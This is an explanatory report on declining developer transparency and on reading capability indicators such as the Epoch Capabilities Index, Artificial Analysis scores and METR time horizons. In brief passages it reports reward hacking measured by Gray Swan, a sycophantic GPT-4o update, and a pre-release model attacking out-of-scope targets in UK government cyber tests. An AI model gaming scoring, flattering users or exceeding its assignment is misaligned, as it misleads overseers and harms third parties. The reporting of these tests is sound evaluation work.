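# Tracking AI capability progress while developers disclose less

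## What outsiders can see of a frontier AI model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Developers, the companies that train these models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They sell access to the models, publish some facts about how they built and tested them, and keep the rest private. Transparency means public access to information about a model and the company that made it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave developers an average score of just over 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, but it also replaced more than half of the earlier criteria.

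Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) uses the case of a law office that wants a model to summarise contracts to show what buyers need to ask. In November 2026 the partner in charge could read in PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking of general ability. The ranking is useful, but she still doesn't know whether the model drops an indemnity clause from one summary in fifty, what text the developer trained it on, where her clients' contracts go after she uploads them, or whether the model that answers in March will be the one she tried in November. She can test for missing clauses herself, but she has to ask the developer about the training text, and it may decline to answer.

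### From training to updates

Training has two broad phases. In pre-training, the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give answers they would rate highly. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes training GPT-4 this way, on data that was partly public and partly licensed. OpenAI's Ryan Lowe told Kahn (*With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, 2023) that the company spent about six months on post-training, using feedback from ChatGPT users and conversations that GPT-4 itself had generated.

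Outsiders learn little more than that about many models. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is a single figure that would fit on any product page. Wan and colleagues examined 13 developers, and only IBM and Writer, a firm that sells models to businesses, disclosed this figure for the final training run.

Testing often gives outsiders many numbers, most of them from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, after OpenAI showed it five solved questions. OpenAI showed it none for HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, and had it write out its reasoning for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Choices like these belong to the harness, the software around a model during a test, including prompts, tools, memory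 and limits on effort. The same model can score differently under another harness, so a percentage reported without these details is hard to compare with other scores. Twelve of the 13 developers published capability results in 2025, according to Wan and colleagues, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts others would need to reproduce them.

The GPT-4 result most likely to get a lawyer's attention was its score on a simulated bar exam, which OpenAI ran itself and reported as around the top 10% of test takers. In the same table of results, GPT-4 scored between the 14th and 44th percentile on AP English Language and Composition, a school exam that arguably tests skills closer to those needed to summarise a contract.

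A model's training data may also contain test questions or close copies of them. The extent of this is called train-test overlap, and where it is high, the test partly measures memory. Wan and colleagues found no developer that adequately disclosed it in 2025. The GPT-4 report disclosed a fair amount about it, though people remember the report for its secrecy. OpenAI rescored each exam without the questions that appeared in the training data, reported the lower of the two scores, and excluded the BIG-bench benchmark after finding parts of it in the training set.

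Developers usually publish results on risks in a system card, a document on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that normally comes out with the model. But according to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing any safety results. During those weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had done any safety testing. Even system cards published on time have gaps. Developers of frontier models rarely publish results on responsible-AI benchmarks, which cover matters such as fairness and privacy, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

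Developers often release a model in steps. Google told the index team that it may test a model internally first, then give it to trusted testers outside the company, then open it to a small share of users, and phase in countries and languages. Most business customers eventually get API access. Their software sends requests to a model on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers and receives the answers, but the customers never get a copy of the model. Some models are never released that widely. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI restricted its cybersecurity model to vetted users in November 2026, so everyone else has to rely on what OpenAI and those users choose to publish.

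Outsiders who can send requests to a model can also test it. An independent evaluation is a test run by a body other than the developer, whatever access the developer gave it. The startup Gray Swan recently measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits gaps in the scoring to get a high mark without doing the task. UA.News' *Моделі OpenAI й Anthropic рідше обходять систему оцінювання*, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. No single developer's system card would include that comparison. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control. It has also developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia, which is relevant when judging its results, though it ranks Nvidia's open models among the worst performers and so shows no obvious sign of favour.

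Developers keep changing a model after its release. All 13 developers in the index publish a change log, but six of them (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) disclosed no protocol for numbering versions and retiring old ones, which makes it hard for customers to be sure which version they are using. Updates can also introduce faults. Transformer describes one that made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic, which OpenAI's own tests had missed. A law office that ran a careful pilot in November would have no protection against a similar change in March unless it tested again.

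Actual use is the hardest thing for outsiders to see. Customers know their own cases, but the developer may see far more, at least on its own services. Wan and colleagues found no developer that published detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model.

### Five kinds of openness

People call an AI developer "open" for at least five different reasons. It can release a model's weights (its trained parameters) so that anyone can download and run the model, which is usually called open weights. It can publish technical facts about training, such as compute and data. It can report its tests in enough detail for others to judge them. It can give researchers access, for example through free API credits or a promise not to sue people who probe the model in good faith. And it can publish information on use and incidents after the model is released.

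A developer can do well on one of these and badly on another. The table shows four developers and their 2025 flagship models, taken from Wan and colleagues.

| | IBM (Granite 3.3) | DeepSeek (R1) | Anthropic (Claude 4) | Writer (Palmyra X5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Compute of the final training run | Disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Disclosed |
| Results of risk tests at release | Published | Not published | Published | Not published |
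| API credits for outside researchers | Yes | None disclosed | Yes | Yes |
| Index questions on usage data met | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The last row somewhat overstates how much the two business suppliers, IBM and Writer, disclose. The index can give credit to a developer that says it lacks a piece of information and names who holds it, and both companies said they lack information on how much their customers use the models and for what purposes. Anthropic, by contrast, has published an analysis of one million conversations.

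DeepSeek's weights are free to download, so a law office could run the model on its own machines, keep client documents in the building, and rely on the weights staying the same. The office would still have no published risk results from the developer. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) warns against assuming that open weights bring wider transparency, and puts Meta and Alibaba in the same group as DeepSeek.

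The licence can restrict access further. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Mistral Medium 3.5 has downloadable weights under a modified licence with a revenue-based exception. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for. However, a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code together.

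### From the GPT-3 paper to the GPT-4 report

Developers used to routinely publish much more about their models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, gave enough detail for an outside engineer to start planning a copy. It includes a table of eight model sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters and 96 layers, and lists that model's batch size and learning rate. OpenAI trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens.

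In 2022, developers still commonly disclosed enough for outsiders to compare their models without having to estimate the basic figures. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists parameters, training tokens and training compute for GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher and Chinchilla. It also reports that the largest PaLM model had 540 billion parameters and took $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, roughly eight times the compute of GPT-3.

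In March 2023 OpenAI published its report on GPT-4 and stopped. Citing the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models, OpenAI said that it would give no further details of the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. The report is long, and it is informative about other things. One section shows that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its error at guessing the next token, from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. The fitted curve was

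$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

where $C$ is training compute, $a$ and $b$ set how the loss falls as compute grows, and $c$ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. In the accompanying chart OpenAI scaled the horizontal axis so that GPT-4 sits at 1. A reader can check how well the prediction worked and comes away with no idea how much compute GPT-4 took.

Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI complained that a 98-page paper disclosed nothing about the contents of the training set, as Kahn reported. Later that year Rishi Bommasani, a leader of the transparency index, told IEEE Spectrum: "As the impact goes up, the transparency of these models and companies goes down." The index rose in 2024 before it fell. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

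### Why developers withhold, and what critics reply

Competition is the first reason developers give for withholding information. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn that OpenAI was secretive about GPT-4 mainly because "it is simply a competitive environment". In later statements that Wan and colleagues collected, Anthropic answers 27 of the 100 index questions by saying that the information is "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google is more specific about compute, saying that exact FLOP figures, together with parameter counts, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach".

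Wan and colleagues reply that some companies publish this information anyway. IBM met every index criterion on the inputs to training, including an estimated cost of $10 million for its Granite 3 8B model, and the researchers conclude that secrecy is largely each company's choice. This is only partly convincing, because Granite 3 8B is small (8 billion parameters, against 175 billion for GPT-3 in 2020) and IBM probably gives away less by explaining it than Google would by explaining Gemini. The researchers also note that developers are most secretive about the models that seem to have taken the most compute. Still, a buyer who is told that nobody can publish such figures can name two companies that did. Buyers may have some influence, since Wan and colleagues suspect that suppliers to businesses disclose more because their customers need the information.

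Wan and colleagues say that lawsuits over training data discourage companies from describing it, and that Anthropic has already settled one case for $1.5 billion. Google did not give the index team this reason. For training data, it cited the risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data that a developer will train on. The legal explanation is plausible as a motive but weak as a justification, because legal exposure is the developer's problem, while the silence leaves everybody else unable to reproduce research or interpret test scores. Developers can also share training data without publishing it, as IBM does by giving access to outside parties such as auditors, according to Stanford HAI.

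Google argues that specific numbers in combination "could help bad actors triangulate even more specifics of our approach" and so expose security weaknesses through reverse engineering. The critics' best evidence against this is about how developers guard their weights against theft. Eight of the 13 developers, including Google and Anthropic, disclosed their safeguards for the index, and Wan and colleagues think that disclosure at that level of detail reduces security little, if at all. But describing safeguards in general terms is different from publishing a FLOP count, so this evidence doesn't fully answer Google's argument. Google, however, doesn't name any attack in its statement that a FLOP count would make easier.

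The risk of misuse is the strongest argument for secrecy, at least about weights and training methods. In an interview with The Verge quoted by Fortune (2023), Sutskever said of OpenAI's earlier practice of sharing its research, "Flat out, we were wrong", because he expected AI to become "extremely, unbelievably potent". He told Kahn that this reason would apply in the future, when models could easily do great harm. Transformer argues, however, that secrecy about test results hinders biosecurity experts and officials, who need to hear immediately if a developer learns that its model can explain new routes to a biological weapon. In the same essay, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy says, "The AI companies kind of both do the homework and grade the homework."

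A reader who commented under that essay accepted the aim but asked how companies could share capability tests without leaking sensitive details to rival laboratories or hostile states, and what kind of audit works under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI had sketched one answer in 2023, when it said it planned to give further technical details to third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Such an arrangement can satisfy a security expert, but the law office would be outside it and would have to decide how far to trust the third party's verdict.

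## Choosing indicators of capability gains

People outside AI developers can use benchmark scores to tell whether models are getting better, and how fast, without a confidential audit. The scores stop being useful for this once a benchmark saturates, meaning the best models score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) states that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months.

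Evaluators have tried three ways to measure progress after a benchmark saturates. A composite index links many benchmarks, so that new ones take over as old ones saturate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long they take people. Other testers write tasks so hard that current models fail nearly all of them. All three approaches have run into saturation again, in different ways.

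### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch and Google DeepMind, describe the statistical model behind it. They assume that each AI model $m$ has a single capability $C_m$, and that each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is then

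$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point, and it is steep when the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard.

Nobody can observe these quantities directly, so the researchers used least squares to find the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. If models A and B both took one test in 2023, and B and C both took another in 2025, the fit can place A and C on the same scale even though they never took the same test.

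The scale is arbitrary, because predicted scores stay the same if the same number is added to every capability and difficulty, or if the scale is stretched and the slopes are flattened to match. The researchers therefore fixed one old benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which give predicted WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, the same models would score 23% and 88%, making the same capability gap far easier to see.

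The derivative of the formula explains saturation. If $s$ is the expected score,

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial C}=\alpha_b\,s(1-s)$$

which is largest at $s=0.5$. At a score of 98%, the same improvement in the model moves the score about one thirteenth as much.

For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One unit in the paper is then roughly 24 points. These are some of the models that held first place, with the 90% intervals that Epoch AI publishes:

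| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | anchor |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | anchor |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

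Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists the model's score as 167. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year. Progress was slower before September 2024. GPT-4 held the top score for nearly a year, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a record, until Claude 3 Opus passed it by 0.3 points.

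It helps to check the index's intervals before naming a new leader. The intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 overlap almost completely, so the index can't show which is better, but it does show that both are far ahead of o1.

Progress sped up in 2024, though the date depends on the method. Ho and colleagues place the break in April, five months before the first reasoning models, with the slope rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Epoch AI notes a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's data in October. When Ho and colleagues ran their detector on simulated data that contained no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, so a detection from this method alone would be weak evidence. The 2024 break is more believable because METR's measurements, which use a different method, also show an acceleration.

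A public index also leaves out models that developers haven't released. Anthropic's own version of the ECI includes its internal models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes METR's finding that scores on this version have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to the newspaper, the models behind the acceleration are unreleased. Outsiders have little evidence to check this figure against. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

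The index has some weaknesses. Epoch refits the whole statistical model as new results come in, so old values change. Gemini 3 Pro's value was 153.99 in one edition and 153.06 in a later one. Some benchmark scores come from developers, who may report the flattering ones. Epoch tries to offset this with its own test runs and independent leaderboards. Developers can also tune models to well-known benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the frontier than they are.

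A single score can hide differences in what models do well. Ho and colleagues found Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. A buyer with a narrow need may do better with one of Epoch's indices for a single domain, such as mathematics, software engineering or cybersecurity.

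### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, calculates its Intelligence Index more simply, as a weighted average. Version 5.0.1, current in late November 2026, combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Artificial Analysis runs the models itself under standard settings, so the index depends less on developers' reports than the ECI does.

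However, the company chooses the weights and some of the conversions. AA-Briefcase, which simulates business projects lasting several weeks, carries 15% of the index. AI judges compare pairs of submissions, and the company turns the results into an Elo rating, as used in chess. It then converts the rating to a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A gain of 100 Elo points therefore adds 0.75 points to the index, but it would add a different amount if the company had chosen another divisor.

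The bigger problem for tracking progress is that Artificial Analysis keeps changing its Intelligence Index. Version 4.0 replaced saturated knowledge benchmarks with harder business tasks, and GPT-5.2 led with 51, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three evaluations, removed one and changed the weights. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models used for grading, which raised scores slightly, and Claude Opus 5 led with 63. In September, the company introduced version 4.3, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead at 53.

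Plotting 51, 63 and 53 on one chart would make it look as if AI got much worse over the summer. Even the gap between two models can change. Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol on 4 September and 6 points above it on 9 September. The new version is the most likely reason for the change.

These changes are mostly improvements. The company has moved towards unpublished test data, which developers can't easily train on, and it replaces evaluations before they stop separating the best models. But a score is only comparable with other scores from the same version. When a new version comes out, the right way to continue is to find an older model that the company has rescored, note its new score, and start a new series from there. The November ranking that put Claude Fable 5.2 first is a decent guide to choosing a model, but the law partner can't use it to measure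 how much models improved over the year.

She should also look at results other than the headline score. Artificial Analysis separately reports an evaluation called Harvey LAB-AA, in which models produce legal documents for 120 tasks and get zero on a task for any material hallucination, meaning an important invented claim. This is much closer to her work than most of the nine evaluations in the index.

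### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure because a percentage score on a benchmark has no obvious meaning outside that benchmark.

METR first has people with relevant expertise attempt each task, mostly software work, and times them. The task's length is the average time of the successful attempts, or an estimate if nobody succeeded. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the probability of success on a task that takes people time $t$ is

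$$p(t)=\sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\big)$$

where $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. This is the ECI's curve again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Epoch infers difficulty from how models score, whereas METR measures it with a stopwatch.

Take an invented model with a horizon of four hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6. It would succeed on 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of sixteen-hour tasks. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon,

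$$h_{80}=h\cdot 2^{-\ln 4/\beta}$$

or about 48 minutes for this model. A company that wants to leave a model unattended should look at the 80% figure first, and should remember that it still means one failure in five.

The hours in a four-hour horizon measure how long a person would take, and the model may need only a few minutes. A model with a four-hour horizon can't necessarily do every job that takes a person four hours. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for sharing the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers, although the underlying tasks are software engineering.

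#### From doubling times to yearly growth

METR reports progress as a doubling time. To convert a doubling time of $d$ days into growth per year, calculate

$$\text{yearly factor}=2^{365/d}$$

Using its January 2026 suite, Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) found that time horizons doubled every 89 days for models released since 2024 and every 131 days for those released since 2023. These rates imply growth of about 17 times and 7 times a year, respectively. Journalists usually quote a doubling time of four months, which implies 8 times a year. Over two years, the 89-day rate would make the horizon nearly 300 times as long, and the 131-day rate about 48 times. Because the choice of starting year makes this much difference, a forecast that quotes only one doubling time deserves suspicion.

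The ECI gives a rough cross-check. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon. At 14 points a year, that implies 2.8 doublings, or roughly sevenfold growth in the horizon each year. The agreement is encouraging but not independent proof, because Epoch derived the conversion from METR's data.

#### How solid the numbers are

METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3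 in either direction. The analysis can't rule out that METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions METR's use of a logarithmic scale. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. METR's chart thus overstates the steep early gains relative to the later ones.

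#### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing The Decoder, METR considered this about the limit of what its existing tasks could measure. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so one more success on those five raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points.

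Locating the curve's midpoint requires failures as well as successes. Once a model solves nearly every task, the midpoint lies beyond most of the data, and its position depends on a few long tasks and on the details of the fit. In March, METR (2026) described correcting a mistake in one such detail, a penalty that keeps the fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less.

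In January, METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but its February progress report (2026) already called the enlarged suite "now nearly saturated". METR also warns in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some models because it lacks the capacity to test them all, so a model's absence from the chart is not evidence that it did badly.

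Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a bigger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The models did worse on work that called for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

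This is probably because developers can most easily train a model with reinforcement learning where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. METR's older suite consists largely of such tasks. For work that can't be checked automatically, including most legal work, buyers will probably see slower gains than the older chart implies.

#### Benchmark tasks and real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, in the company's own research work, its agents succeeded in October on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Naam argues from data like these, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing.

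Naam is right that the horizons of OpenAI's agents are lower. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's tasks, while OpenAI's agents, which had newer models available, succeeded less than 50% of the time on tasks of two to four hours. Whether progress is also slower depends on the success rate used. A rough fit of METR's curve through OpenAI's two bands puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months, which is close to METR's trend. In the same fit, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The fit uses just two points, and the 80% figures lie outside the range of the data, but they agree with Naam's observation that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts had predicted. Models seem to be getting better at long tasks faster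 than they are becoming reliable on short ones.

The figures are OpenAI's own estimates, and they don't show the large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the inference and serving systems that run finished models.

### Hard test sets and government tests

On a very hard test set, models at first score close to zero, where the curve is as flat as it is near 100%, so real improvements hardly show. Later the scores rise quickly. The ECI's formula gives a rough estimate of how long a benchmark stays useful. The top score goes from 5% to 95% when the capability of the best model rises by $2\ln 19/\alpha_b$, or about $5.9/\alpha_b$ units. At the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues estimated for the frontier, this takes about two years for a benchmark with a slope $\alpha_b$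 of 5, and about 13 months for one with a slope of 10.

FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of very difficult mathematics problems, lasted about 14 months. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In a December 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues still ranked it among the hardest benchmarks, but warned that they were probably overestimating the difficulty of new benchmarks because few models had yet done well on them. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version and Epoch had declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

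Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that people can all solve, rose faster. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best frontier model scored 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. OpenAI claims that Astra saturates the test, and it did reach 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed. How much headroom the test has left therefore depends on the harness.

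Researchers keep releasing hard new tests. In July 2026, Epoch launched EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether a model learns from experience, and found that models perform poorly on it. Tests like this are good for spotting a new ability early, but few remain useful long enough to measure the rate of progress over several years.

Governments also test models, sometimes with access that the public doesn't have. The UK government's AI Security Institute develops Inspect, the open-source testing framework that METR adopted in January. In September, the institute reported on simulated cyberattacks by a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of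 runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

No outside customer could have produced that comparison, and both scores are far below the maximum. But the percentage depends on both what a model can do and what it is inclined to do. If the next model scored 10%, it might be worse at hacking or just less inclined to do it. An insurer that covers cyber losses should read such results alongside a measure of skill alone, such as Epoch's cyber index.

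### Picking a small set

Headroom is the first thing to check, because a saturated indicator will show no progress even if capabilities improve. The derivative above implies that a benchmark keeps at least 64% of its maximum sensitivity while the best model scores between 20% and 80%, but only 19% at a score of 95%. An organisation should start looking for a replacement when the best score passes 80%, and run the old and new tests together for a while so that the series overlap.

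Independence is harder to judge, because it comes in degrees. Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, while Epoch combines its own runs with developers' figures. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the ECI, funded the research paper behind it, though Epoch has published the code. OpenAI's figure of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, comes from the company's announcement. A developer's figure can be correct, but an organisation shouldn't base its only series on one.

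Every recorded score needs its version number and date, and an uncertainty interval where one exists. Without versions and dates, a series such as 51, 63 and 53 is hard to interpret. If two models' intervals overlap heavily, the result should count as a tie and not as a reason to change supplier.

Relevance probably deserves more weight than it usually gets. A general index is a fair guide to whether the technology is moving, and a bad guide to whether it can do one particular job. Most organisations could manage with four indicators:

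| Indicator | What to use it for | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Pace of general progress over years | Download the whole series each time, since old values change |
| METR's time horizon | Length of software tasks that models can do alone | Read the 80% figure too; treat old-suite values above 16 hours as lower bounds |
| One hard test set, scored by its maintainer | Early signs of a new ability | Replace it once the best score passes 80% |
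| One evaluation close to the organisation's own work | Choosing between models | Compare scores only within a version |

For the law office, the fourth indicator would be Harvey LAB-AA, which is the one to consult before buying. The first is mainly useful to the partner for deciding how soon to look again. At 14 points a year, the best model next November should be further ahead of today's best than Claude Fable 5 was of GPT-5, so a pilot that fails this winter is worth repeating by the summer. An insurer could replace the fourth indicator with Epoch's cyber index, and a research group that wants models to write its code could rely more on the second.

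Checking these indicators once a quarter is enough for most purposes. The top-ranked model changes more often than that, but many of the leads are within the margin of error.

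## Checking a published capability score

Before relying on a published score, a reader should find out who ran the test, which version of the model they tested, and which harness and effort setting they used. The reader should also check whether the tasks are public, how many there were, and how wide the score's uncertainty interval is as a result. It also matters how the testers scored cheating, because in one recent case that choice changed the result by a factor of more than 20.

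### Who ran the test, and on which model

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and claimed that it scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Outsiders have checked these figures to very different degrees, although the figures look alike in the announcement. ARC Prize ran ARC-AGI-3 itself, whereas Willison, who reviews new models on his blog, lists the ExploitBench result with OpenAI's self-reported scores.

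The tester's own page is worth checking. In the OpenAI announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize praises Astra for beating "our" human baseline for efficiency, but the Japanese edition attributes that baseline to OpenAI. ARC Prize set it by testing about 500 members of the public.

Outside testers may also work under conditions the developer sets. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, but adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information.

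OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. A result from such a version helps a public body judge what the model could do if someone misused it. Customers shouldn't expect the same performance from the version they can buy.

### Harness and effort

Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 were published on the same day, and both are correct, but they come from different harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

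The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2%, twice its low-effort score, so scores at some settings are not a reliable guide to scores at others. In the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake in its own launch coverage. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still an enormous gain over 7.8%. The Standard score is the right one for comparing models, while the 99.9% is a better guide to what a customer could get by building on OpenAI's own tools.

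Harnesses matter much less on some tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 coding tasks, each in three harnesses. Scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Token use varied more. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. The harness probably made much more difference in ARC-AGI-3 because a model there has to remember what it has learned about an unfamiliar game, whereas a coding agent can reread the files.

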